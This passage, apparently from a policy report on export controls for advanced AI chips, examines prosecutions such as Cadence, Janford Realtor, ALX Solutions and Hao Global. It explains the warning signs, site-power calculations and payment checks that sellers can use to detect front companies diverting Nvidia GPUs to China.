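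The first sale, from Nvidia to Aivres, would still need no licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent applies only to destinations outside the United States. Aivres may not be the only such customer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Suppliers to these companies have to judge for themselves whether the chips are meant for someone abroad.

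### Cadence's customer in Changsha

The Cadence case concerns an alias, and much more of the evidence is public because the company admitted the facts. Cadence supplied chip-design tools, not GPUs, to the listed university, which used the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC). BIS counts 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million. BIS did not add the alias to the university's entry until June 2022, 21 months after Cadence had stopped supplying CSCC, so a name search would have found no match at any time during the violations.

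The address in Cadence's customer database, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. By the method described above, the two addresses are 85% similar. In June 2019 BIS added 47 Deya Road to the university's entry, but the customer's address is only 69% similar to that one because the house number also differs. Software with an 80% threshold would have missed the match. Looking up the customer's address on a map would have been a better test.

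Staff in China had clearer evidence that CSCC was tied to the university. In 2014 a sales representative asked for invitations to a training event in France for seven people from CSCC. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary addressed the letters to the university's School of Computer and wrote that the university would pay the attendees' expenses. It sent similar letters after BIS listed the university for its work on the TianHe supercomputers. In 2017 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region told a senior colleague that CSCC was the "design arm" of the maker of the TianHe supercomputer. The colleague replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs."

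Some employees also hid the connection. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day of the listing that sales to the university would now need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. Anyone searching company email for the English name would have missed those messages. In 2019 an employee had a weekly report recalled and replaced with a version that no longer linked CSCC to the Chinese military.

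Cadence's American legal team found the links in September 2020, after a change in the EAR prompted deeper checks, and stopped exports to CSCC. Information about the links had been available inside the company for years.

On 28 July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy. It was expected to spend three years on probation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalties over $95 million, but the total was $140 million because the agencies credited part of each against the other. The plea agreement needed a federal judge's approval. The latest official summary, the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), updated in September 2025, still describes an agreement to plead guilty and mentions no sentence.

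### Shared addresses, managers and orders

BIS's flag for a shared or similar address is most useful when the match is precise. Two companies with the same suite and telephone number are probably connected, but companies that only share an office tower may be unrelated. Sellers should screen addresses as well as names, because some Entity List entries give only an address. According to JD Supra, these address-only entries don't count as owners under the Affiliates Rule.

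Shared managers are harder to find because the screening list does not normally name a listed company's staff. The seller has to compare the new customer's leadership with the listed company's websites, filings and conference papers. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over 100 million shipped to China*, which draws on a 2024 New York Times report, gives the example of Nettrix. Managers from Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, founded Nettrix after the US sanctioned Sugon. Nettrix became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft worked with Nettrix and said they were complying with the law.

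Engineers change jobs often, so one former employee of a listed company is weak evidence. The concern is greater if several senior people leave together soon after the company is listed and start a new one in the same business. BIS treats the overlap as especially serious if the seller once supplied the listed company with much the same product. A seller can ask when the managers left and whether they still hold shares or posts at the old company.

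Cadence's next decision shows both this sign and the red flag of a new customer that wants a listed company's old order. After cutting off CSCC, Cadence agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with some of the same staff. An employee handling the transfer called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer". Cadence moved software and designs to Phytium until February 2021, then stopped all business with it on 31 March, about a week before BIS listed Phytium too. The Justice Department counted the transfer against Cadence when it settled the case.

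In a GPU sale, the equivalent might be a new customer ordering an unusual rack layout or cooling system that the seller once designed for a company now on the list. The sales team may not recognise the design, but an engineer who worked on the original could. Sellers that build servers to order can make this easier by keeping a record of the designs they made for customers that BIS later listed.

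### The Affiliates Rule

DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that before September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a company also covered its foreign branch offices, but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. BIS had to list each subsidiary by name for the restrictions to apply to it. The Affiliates Rule removed that need for foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies.

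Suppose two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a cloud provider in Osaka, and Japanese investors own the other 45%. Neither listed company owns half, but the rule counts ownership "individually or in the aggregate" (BIS, 2025), so their combined 55% brings the provider under it. If the second company sold 10 percentage points of its stake to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 45% and the rule would no longer apply. Where listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

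A buyer can also be restricted through indirect ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer. Under the Treasury's own 50% rule, the holding company is itself restricted because a listed company owns more than half of it. Its full 50% stake therefore counts, so the buyer is restricted too. Multiplying the two stakes would give only 30% and miss the restriction. Davis Polk thinks BIS would probably calculate ownership the same way as the Treasury.

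The main argument for the rule is that listing subsidiaries one by one is slow. BIS listed the six subsidiaries two years after it listed Inspur Group. If Inspur owned at least half of each, the rule would have covered them all from the day Inspur was listed. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* presents the rule as a response to diversion. BIS also expects exporters to adapt easily, because many have long followed the Treasury's rule.

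Critics object to the burden on exporters. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* calls the rule a sharp departure from earlier practice and notes that exporters are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about a customer's shareholders is still a violation. No official list names all the companies covered, so exporters have to work out ownership from records that may be incomplete or out of date. A fixed ownership threshold is also easy to stay under. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that the rule does not cover a company if listed parties control it but own less than half.

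Neither of the main cases above would have fallen under the rule. Inspur's reported stake in Aivres is below 50%, and Mondaq's *BIS Expands Impact of US Export Controls with 50 Percent Rule* confirms that the rule doesn't cover US companies anyway. CSCC was another name for the university, so share ownership wasn't an issue. The rule still makes sense for ordinary foreign subsidiaries, but it would help a GPU seller less than finding out who runs the customer and who will use the machines.

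BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, so until then the listed shareholders' 55% stake in the Osaka provider does not by itself make a licence necessary. The seller must still check where the provider's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The listed shareholders are also still a red flag under BIS's statement on "significant minority ownership", quoted in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts 50 Percent Rule* (2025).

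The seller should therefore ask what the two listed shareholders get from their investment. If they receive only dividends, and the provider can show who its customers are, the sale may be fine. If the shareholders appoint most of the directors, paid for the servers or have reserved part of the computing power, the seller has reason to think the chips are for them. It should hold the order unless the provider can explain the arrangement or BIS grants a licence.

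## Janford Realtor: a business that had no use for the chips

Aivres builds servers and Cadence's customer designed chips, so their orders fit their businesses, and a supplier had to look into owners, addresses and staff to find anything wrong. In a case from Tampa, Florida, a supplier could have been suspicious of the buyer's name alone, Janford Realtor, LLC. Prosecutors say the company was a front for buying Nvidia GPUs and sending them to China.

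### The charges and the plea

On 19 November 2025 federal agents arrested four men in Florida, Alabama and California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho of Tampa and Cham Li of San Leandro, California, owned and controlled Janford. Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, allegedly supplied GPUs through his electronics company. The fourth man, Jing Chen, was a Chinese citizen living in Tampa on a student visa. Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn report in *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China* that, according to the indictment, three of the men found buyers in China, who ordered through Janford.

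The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and involved four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The A100 is an older chip, but it can still train and run AI models, and like the others it needs a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say none of the men applied for one, and that they used false paperwork and fake contracts to send the chips through Malaysia and Thailand. More than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China allegedly funded the scheme.

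Axelbank (2026) reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man pleaded guilty in December 2026 to federal export violations for using the fake property office to smuggle AI technology to China. Two of the four defendants, Ho and Chen, lived in Tampa. One man's plea does not prove the charges against the others.

### What a supplier could have seen

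A supplier dealing with Janford would have had a name, an address and an order. The name was that of a realty company and the order was for GPUs, and a mismatch between a buyer's business and the product is one of the oldest signs on BIS's general list. Gregory Kehoe, the US Attorney in charge of the case, called the business "a round peg in a square hole", according to Axelbank, in *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Kehoe was asking why a Tampa realty company would send GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. A supplier delivering to an American address might not have known about the exports, but could still have asked why a realty company wanted the chips.

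Axelbank describes Janford's address, in an office building at the corner of Kennedy and Westshore Boulevards, as phony. A supplier could have seen on a map that the building was not a data centre, and might have learned from the landlord whether Janford rented space there. The supplier could also have checked Florida's online register of licensed property brokers. A missing licence would have been another red flag, but even a valid one would not have explained why a property broker was buying GPUs.

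In May 2025 Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". The A100s had already left, so whoever sold them could not have known about the attempt. A later supplier that found it in company records would have had good reason to see it as another warning, because the company was trying to change its name to suit its purchases.

Investigators learned the rest later, using powers that suppliers don't have. They could trace the wire transfers, identify the buyers in China and compare the contracts with what actually happened. They also concluded that Janford had never taken part in a property transaction. A supplier could hardly have proved that, though it might have noticed that the company advertised no houses.

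If the charges are right, at least one of Janford's suppliers already knew about the smuggling. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the indictment describes Raymond as chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Ho and others allegedly bought chips from him and from at least one other US company, which the indictment does not name. Ho faces four counts of violating export law and Raymond only two, which suggests that Raymond did not supply all four shipments.

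Raymond's own business suited the product. On LinkedIn he presented himself as the operator of Bitworks, a certified Nvidia cloud partner, and as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company. Corvex told Gerut that it had no part in the alleged activities, that Raymond had been a consultant, and that it had withdrawn a job offer to him. After the arrests, Nvidia said that even small sales of older products on the secondary market receive strict scrutiny. But anyone who checked only whether Raymond's company was a plausible buyer of GPUs would have found that it was. The mismatch was in the next sale, from the distributor to Janford. A server maker or large distributor would have seen it only by also checking its reseller's customers.

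### Testing whether an order fits the buyer

BIS advises sellers to check whether a new customer's line of business fits the goods it ordered. It does not explain how to do this for GPUs, and almost any company that orders them can say it is "doing AI". A seller can learn more by asking what the company did before this order, who will operate the machines, and why it needs so many.

Company registers, trade licences and old copies of a website show what a business did last year. A company that has run servers before should be able to name the site and the equipment. If it is new to computing, the seller should look for the people it has hired. A customer that rents space in somebody else's data centre can have the technicians there replace broken parts, so it may need only a few engineers, but it still needs someone who knows what the machines are for.

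That person should be able to answer technical questions without much preparation. Nvidia sells many of its data-centre GPUs in two forms, as modules that sit together on one large board and as cards that slot into a more ordinary server. They are not interchangeable, so a buyer who doesn't mind which it gets has probably not planned a system. The seller can also ask:

- Which models or programs will run on the machines?
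- What network will connect the servers?
- How much power can each rack supply, and does the site use air or liquid cooling?
- Why does the job need this chip and not a cheaper one?

A real customer will often raise these points before the seller does, because a wrong answer would leave it with expensive machines that it can't use. Someone buying for an undisclosed customer may know only the model number and the quantity. An honest purchasing manager may not know much more, so the seller should ask to speak to an engineer before drawing a conclusion.

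Janford's alleged purchases would have been hard to explain as one project. They covered three kinds of GPU, and a company building a training cluster usually prefers a single kind, because in a mixed cluster the faster chips wait for the slower ones. Fifty GPUs is also an awkward number for servers that hold eight each, since six servers take 48. The last two could be spares, and some servers hold fewer than eight, but the buyer should be able to explain this. A vendor that handled only one shipment would have seen less of this pattern.

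A seller can judge the size of an order more easily after working out what the stated job needs. Suppose a property firm wants a language model to write its listings. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 70 gigabytes. Two 80-gigabyte A100s can hold it, so 400 could run 200 copies. Each copy can write many listings at once, and only an enormous agency would need more than a few copies. Training a large model from scratch could use all 400 chips, but a firm planning to do that would have researchers and a large dataset.

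The seller can also compare the price with the buyer's income. In another case, prosecutors allege that three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, or about $227,000 per server (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). At that price, a hundred servers would cost nearly $23 million, more than four years' revenue for a firm that takes in $5 million a year. Young AI companies sometimes spend far more than they earn, but they can name their investors or lenders.

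A home address is a red flag only when the order is too large for personal use. A researcher may reasonably want one or two cards at home, and many founders register a company at their house. A large American house might have a 200-amp electricity supply at 240 volts, which gives 48 kilowatts at most. That could run four servers with eight H100s each if almost nothing else in the house were on. For a larger order, the founder should be able to name a data centre.

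### Whether the site can run the machines

The same calculation works for any site. An H100 in its standard server version draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. The processors, memory, network cards and fans bring the server's total to about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred servers draw about a megawatt (MW).

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power the servers need. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, the power entering the building divided by the power reaching the computers. At a site with a ratio of 1.3, a hundred servers need 1.3 MW in all. The table applies this ratio to four order sizes and also lists the chips' total processing performance (TPP).

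| Eight-GPU H100 servers | GPUs | Power for the servers | Power with cooling and losses | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | 0.1 MW | 0.13 MW | 1.3 million |
| 95 | 760 | 0.95 MW | 1.2 MW | 12 million |
| 750 | 6,000 | 7.5 MW | 9.8 MW | 95 million |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 10 MW | 13 MW | 126 million |

Even ten servers are too many for an ordinary office suite. If each of the ten supercomputers in the Janford case was an eight-GPU server, the ten would have drawn about 100 kilowatts, twice the electrical supply of a large house. The 400 A100s would have needed between 100 and 160 kilowatts for the chips alone, depending on the version. Nobody could have run the hardware from either order at the Westshore Boulevard address, so Janford would have had to name another site.

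In its 2025 guidance, BIS asks for additional scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 MW of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could give Chinese companies enough computing power to train AI models for weapons programmes or military intelligence. The 10 MW seems to refer to the power of the servers alone, which would put the threshold at about 1,000 H100 servers. If it also includes cooling and losses, the threshold is about 770.

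A sale below either figure is not necessarily safe. The order for 750 servers would have stayed under 10 MW even with cooling, assuming eight H100s per server. The November 2026 rule also sets a much lower limit for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and 95 servers drawing less than 1 MW can reach it. A seller that still asks about tenants only at sites above 10 MW could overlook a sale ten times larger than the rule allows without a licence.

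Many older data centres supply less than 10 kilowatts to each rack, so a site could have a megawatt available in total and still be unable to run even one of these servers in a normal rack. The seller should ask for the power per rack, the cooling method and the number of empty racks, then check whether the order fits.

The answers are more reliable if they come from the data centre rather than the buyer. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run this type of server. It also recommends a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor. The seller should find the data centre's contact details independently, because a buyer could give a false phone number for a site that doesn't exist. If the building is unfinished, the customer can show the construction schedule and electricity contract, and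 the seller can deliver in stages as power becomes available.

A suitable site doesn't prove that the servers will go there, because a buyer may rent real space as cover and send them elsewhere. The power calculation can show that a buyer's story is impossible, but sellers need other evidence to confirm that it is true.

### When an unlikely buyer is a real one

One objection to these tests is that companies in every industry now buy AI servers. A bank may want them to detect fraud, a hospital to read scans, and an insurer to process claims without sending the data to a cloud company. Sellers who suspected every buyer outside the computer industry would investigate many honest customers and might lose some. They might also pay too little attention to smugglers whose companies have names like "Cloud Technologies".

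The objection is right that a seller can now learn very little from a buyer's industry alone. It is weaker when the order is large and nobody at the company can explain it. Firms outside computing can usually rent GPUs, and a first project rarely needs hundreds of them. A firm that decides to buy should therefore have a reason, such as confidential data or a workload heavy enough to make renting more expensive.

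Suppose a medium-sized drug company orders 20 H100 servers to predict how new molecules will bind to proteins. The servers contain 160 GPUs and draw about 200 kilowatts. The company introduces the chemist who leads the project, shows two years of rising bills for rented GPUs, and has a contract with a data centre for 300 kilowatts, which the data centre confirms. These facts come from different sources and are consistent, so the seller can record them and ship the order.

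Suppose the same company's purchasing manager says only that the servers are "for research", asks for delivery to a warehouse, and cannot name anyone who will use them. The drug company may be genuine and still be buying for someone else, and its long history in medicine would not show where the servers are going. A letter from a director repeating that the servers are for research would not resolve the doubt, because it adds no fact that the seller can check. The seller should hold the order until it has spoken to the people who will run the servers and to staff at the site that will house them.

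### Cross-checking declared use against line of business

Avellar and Grunewald propose making this comparison a formal procedure. The customer declares its line of business, the work it intends to run and the regions where it will install the chips, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. An accredited auditor then compares the declaration with official records, such as company registrations, annual reports and financial statements. If they are consistent, a standard form confirming this goes to an online platform run by BIS, where software reviews it. Neither the platform nor a system for accrediting auditors exists yet, but a seller can already do the comparison itself.

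Avellar and Grunewald would give the second step to auditors with local expertise, because some countries' records are hard to obtain and customers may falsify the copies they hand over. They would also limit the procedure to orders above a certain size so that it doesn't burden small sales. Because chips keep improving and factories keep making more of them, BIS would have to review the threshold regularly or tie it to something like the amount of computing power produced each year. Otherwise the procedure would cover more and more ordinary customers.

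Janford would have struggled with the first two steps. If it had declared a property business, it would have had to explain why it needed hundreds of GPUs. Had it claimed to be an AI business instead, the auditor would have found a company called Janford Realtor with no sign of any AI work. The AI claim would have looked more plausible if Janford had succeeded in changing its name, so the auditor should check both a company's current name and business and when it adopted them.

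Checking whether a customer's business fits its order could miss a more careful smuggler, who would not have chosen a property firm. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a company whose stated business justifies a large order, and they rate the check low in effectiveness on its own. They consider it best suited to places where the risk of diversion is not high, or as one check among several. The check is worth applying to buyers in the United States too, where the risk might not seem high, because the company in this case was in Florida.

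The attempt to buy 750 servers shows how people might prepare for such a check. According to Gerut, the authorities accuse Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English of inventing end users in Thailand. Kelly allegedly told English about another company that had a convincing website, investor presentations and financial records. English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. The order still failed because of a company's compliance controls, as did a second attempt to buy 500 servers. As of May 2026, prosecutors had until June to decide whether to formally charge the three men.

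For an order of that size, the seller should insist on speaking to an engineer who can discuss the network, and on calling the data centre to confirm the buyer's contract for several megawatts. Both are harder to produce than a website and a set of accounts, which anyone can put together in a few days.

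## ALX Solutions: payment from companies that were not the buyer

Payments can expose a front company even when its accounts are fake, because a bank transfer carries the sender's name. In a case from El Monte, near Los Angeles, prosecutors say the exporter shipped restricted Nvidia GPUs to companies in Singapore and Malaysia, while the money for them came from Hong Kong and mainland China.

### The charges

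Federal agents arrested Shiwei Yang on 2 August 2025, and Chuan Geng surrendered the same day. They allegedly exported GPUs to China without a licence through their company, ALX Solutions, and face up to 20 years in prison, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the chips at tens of millions of dollars and dates the exports to between October 2022 and July 2025. According to the complaint, ALX was founded shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for these chips.

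Investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. One of them, in December 2024, allegedly had a false label. US customs officers checked it and found H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s, according to court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but it is powerful enough to need a licence for export to China.

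None of the companies that received the shipments paid ALX. Prosecutors say that ALX instead received numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. The lack of payment from the recipients would mean little on its own, because forwarders don't normally pay for the goods they move. But if the chips were really for buyers in Singapore or Malaysia, at least some of the money would probably have come from there.

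The BBC also reports a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million. ALX allegedly told the server maker Super Micro that the equipment was for a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not verify that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given. At $227,000 per eight-GPU server, the price in the case of the invented Thai end users, the invoice would cover about 125 servers, or 1,000 chips. ALX had three known employees. Super Micro said it was committed to complying with export rules and would not comment on the case.

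The Justice Department says the defendants' phones contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia. Its account, last updated in November 2025, records no plea or verdict. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published in December 2026, mentions guilty pleas and judgments among the five prosecutions, but no outcome for Geng or Yang.

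### Who sees the foreign money

If ALX, a California company, paid from its own bank account, Super Micro's finance staff saw a domestic transfer from the customer named on the order, which would have looked normal. The money from Hong Kong and China had already arrived in ALX's account. ALX's bank could see those transfers, but it probably did not see the export papers and so could not compare the two. ALX had all the information, but prosecutors accuse the people who ran it.

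Two other cases followed a similar pattern, with an American company standing between money from China and at least some of the suppliers. Transfers from China allegedly funded the Janford scheme, and investigators traced more than $50 million from China to Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty in October 2025.

A supplier can still ask about the earlier payment. Few three-person resellers have $28.4 million of their own, so the money for such an order must come from a lender, an investor or the next customer. If the customer is paying, the reseller can show the customer's purchase order and the bank record of the customer's deposit, blacking out the prices if it wants to hide its margin. If the charges are right, ALX would have had to produce a record with a Chinese or Hong Kong payer on it, forge one, or refuse. To guard against forgery, the supplier can ask the reseller for permission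 to confirm the transfer with the reseller's bank.

A seller that exports directly can spot third-party payments more easily, because the foreign payment arrives in its own account. Banks generally pass on the sender's name with an international transfer. But accounting software often matches payments to invoices by number and amount, so a third party's payment can settle an invoice without anyone reading the sender's name. The seller can set the software to compare names as in watchlist screening and hold any payment whose sender differs from the customer. Someone in finance then has to tell the compliance office, which may not otherwise find out.

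### What the payment signs suggest

The only payment flag on BIS's two lists is an offer to pay cash for something that buyers normally finance. In business, "cash" often means paying in full without borrowing, and in that sense the flag can apply to GPUs. A lender that takes the servers as security for a loan has to be able to find them if the borrower stops paying, so it will want their serial numbers and address and may send someone to look at them. A buyer who plans to send the servers to China can't allow those checks.

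A buyer who pays in full before shipping can avoid a credit check, because the seller has no credit to approve. Sellers of expensive hardware often take a deposit and collect the rest on delivery or some weeks later, and they look into the customer's finances before agreeing to this. Cadence's finance staff came across warning signs about its customer in Changsha during such a check.

Payment from a company other than the buyer is a stronger sign, since whoever pays for the chips usually expects something in return. The seller has screened the buyer, and perhaps the end user, but knows nothing about the company paying. If that company is also in a country unconnected with the deal, the buyer has to explain that too. BIS combines these two signs in its training slides. In March 2023 the Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments jointly warned businesses about payments from a country or company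 not named in the end-user certification, the customer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. The warning was about Russia, but the same reasoning applies to chip sales.

A last-minute change of payer may mean that the first payer's bank refused the transfer, or that the real customer has grown impatient and paid directly. By then, the compliance office has usually screened the parties, the servers are built, and the sales team wants to ship before the end of the quarter. The new payer should still go through the same screening as the original one, even if this delays delivery.

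Indifference to price is the weakest of these signs, because during a shortage a cloud company might also pay too much without complaint to keep its place in the queue. Normally, a company that will run the servers itself compares quotes and asks for discounts, since it has to earn back their cost. A smuggler can pass the cost on to buyers in China who have few other ways of getting the chips. Suppose a $227,000 server sells there for 30% more, which leaves a margin of $68,100 before expenses. A smuggler who overpays the supplier by 5%, or $11,350, still has a margin of $56,750.

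### What banks look for

The EAR's ban on financing a sale with knowledge of a violation applies to anyone, including banks. In October 2024 BIS issued guidance recommending that financial institutions check customers against restricted-party lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and review transactions for red flags. One of these flags is a late change in the route of a payment, so that money due from a country of concern comes through a different country or company instead. BIS did not generally expect banks to screen payments for export violations in real time, except against a narrower set of names, such as people under denial orders. A bank may therefore notice a suspicious payment only after the money, and perhaps the servers, have moved.

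BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, had earlier issued a joint notice on the evasion of export controls worldwide. According to AMLP Forum, a website for anti-money-laundering professionals, the notice listed red flags and introduced a new key term for banks to use in reports of such cases. The term helps investigators find these reports among the many others that banks file.

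Chip smuggling can be hard to distinguish from other crimes from payments alone. In August 2025 the Treasury warned banks about Chinese networks that launder money for Mexican drug cartels. According to GTR's *US fires warning over Mexican cartels, Chinese money laundering networks*, the warning signs include small firms that get money from China, Hong Kong, Mexico or the UAE without any known connection there, and electronics sellers whose income does not match the scale of their operations. A bank could have matched a company like ALX to both descriptions and suspected drug money. Jason Prince, a former chief counsel to the Treasury's sanctions office, told GTR that banks "can't just look at the financial transactions in isolation" and must also consider the trade behind them.

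FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* also lists a May 2026 alert on the front companies and financial middlemen that Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses to evade sanctions. Bank staff could apply parts of both warnings to chip smuggling, but the Treasury wrote them about cartels and Iran.

The seller won't normally learn of a bank's suspicions, because the bank reports them to FinCEN and US law forbids it to tell the people involved in the transaction about the report. Payment records have therefore been more useful for building cases than for stopping shipments. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for chips that prove their location by radio, points out that investigators reconstructed the ALX shipments from payment and shipping records months or years later. The $1 million payment from China came 19 months before the arrests.

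### Innocent explanations and how to confirm them

Honest companies often pay from one country for goods delivered in another. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in its 2025 financial year, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%, because many customers handle their invoices there and take delivery elsewhere. A seller that refused every such order would lose much legitimate business, so it needs a way to confirm the buyer's explanation. The table lists the most common explanations and a document that would support each.

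| Explanation | Document to ask for | What to check in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A treasury company pays the bills for the whole corporate group | The parent's annual report or an official ownership record showing both companies | Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| A leasing firm is buying the servers for the customer to use | The signed lease | Who will use the servers, at which site, and whether the leasing firm may inspect them |
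| A bank or investment fund is lending the money | The loan agreement, or a letter from the lender | Whether the loan is for these servers |
| A cloud provider's customer has paid in advance for computing time | The service contract | Where that customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how many chips it will use |
| The buyer uses a payment agent because dollars are scarce in its country | The agency agreement and the record of the buyer's own payment to the agent | Whether the amounts and dates agree |
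| The buyer is prepaying because chips are in short supply | The seller's own quotation or terms of sale | Whether the seller asked for prepayment or the buyer offered it |
| The buyer is too new to get credit | The investment agreement and a bank record of the money arriving | Who the investors are |

The seller should screen the payer in all these cases. It should also contact the leasing firm or lender using details it found independently, because a buyer that forges a lease can also supply a false phone number.

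A genuine document can also reveal a different problem, such as payment from a company that is not the buyer. Suppose a cloud company in Osaka orders 100 H100 servers at $227,000 each, $22.7 million in all. It pays a 30% deposit of $6.8 million from its own account. Two days before shipping, the remaining $15.9 million arrives from a trading company in Hong Kong that nobody has mentioned. The seller holds the shipment and asks who the trading company is.

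The buyer might answer that the payer is the group's treasury company and produce an annual report to prove it. That would explain the payment, but if the report shows that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hong Kong, the sale needed a licence from the beginning. Or the buyer might say that the trading company has paid in advance for computing time. Renting all 800 chips to a Hong Kong company would exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule, but renting out half would not if the site and any linked data centres supply little or nothing else to the same company.

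If the trading company is leasing the servers to the buyer, the lease should require the buyer to keep them in Osaka unless the trading company agrees to a move. The seller should also ask why the lease came up only after the money arrived, because a company usually arranges financing for a $22.7 million purchase well before delivery.

The buyer might offer to have the $15.9 million returned and pay it again from its own account. The seller shouldn't accept this until it knows who the trading company is. The trading company could send the money to Osaka first, and the seller would then see only a payment from its own customer, as ALX's supplier probably did.

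## Hao Global and Earthmade: false end users and indirect routes

A seller that learns little from a payment can still ask where the chips are going. In a Texas case, the chips were supposed to stay in the United States, while the paperwork in a California case listed Malaysia as the destination. Chips from both ended up in China, according to a guilty plea in the Texas case and an indictment in the California one.

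### Hao Global's purchases in North Carolina

On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into GPU smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They allegedly falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

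Much of that total probably never left the country. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a Covering Katy News article that draws on court documents, reports that Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a North Carolina supplier but paid only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling, and the court was due to sentence him on 18 February 2026. The Justice Department last updated its account of the case three weeks earlier, so that account does not include the outcome.

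The first sale was worth $10.8 million. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without an export licence. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect them, and on 25 November they left for Singapore. The shipping papers listed them as "Computer Servers". In affidavits described by CyberScoop, BIS investigators ranked the chips among the most sensitive technologies the US controls.

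- **Declared path:** supplier in North Carolina → Hao Global in Texas, with no export unless licensed
- **Actual path:** supplier in North Carolina → Singapore → Hong Kong

The supplier had its best chance to notice a problem before the chips shipped. Hao Global gave a fake address and operated from a vacant office suite. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei told reporters that it was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). A site visit or a call to the landlord might have stopped the first sale.

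The company register would have been less help. Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014 but left it inactive until October 2024, so a supplier that checked only the company's age would have seen a ten-year history. The supplier could have learned more by asking for old invoices or the name of a previous supplier.

The size of the orders was also a reason to ask where the machines would run. In the case of the invented Thai end users, the price was $227,000 per eight-GPU server. At that price, $160.8 million would buy about 700 servers, which would draw about 7 megawatts. A company with that much power under contract could easily name the data centre.

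Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. The chips were enough for four servers, a tiny part of what Hsu had ordered.

### Why a domestic sale is hard to judge

When one American company sells to another and delivers inside the country, nobody has to file an export declaration. If the buyer later sends the servers abroad, somebody must file one stating what they are, who will receive them and in which country. The first seller normally does not see that declaration. Its own records show a US buyer and a US warehouse, and those records may be accurate.

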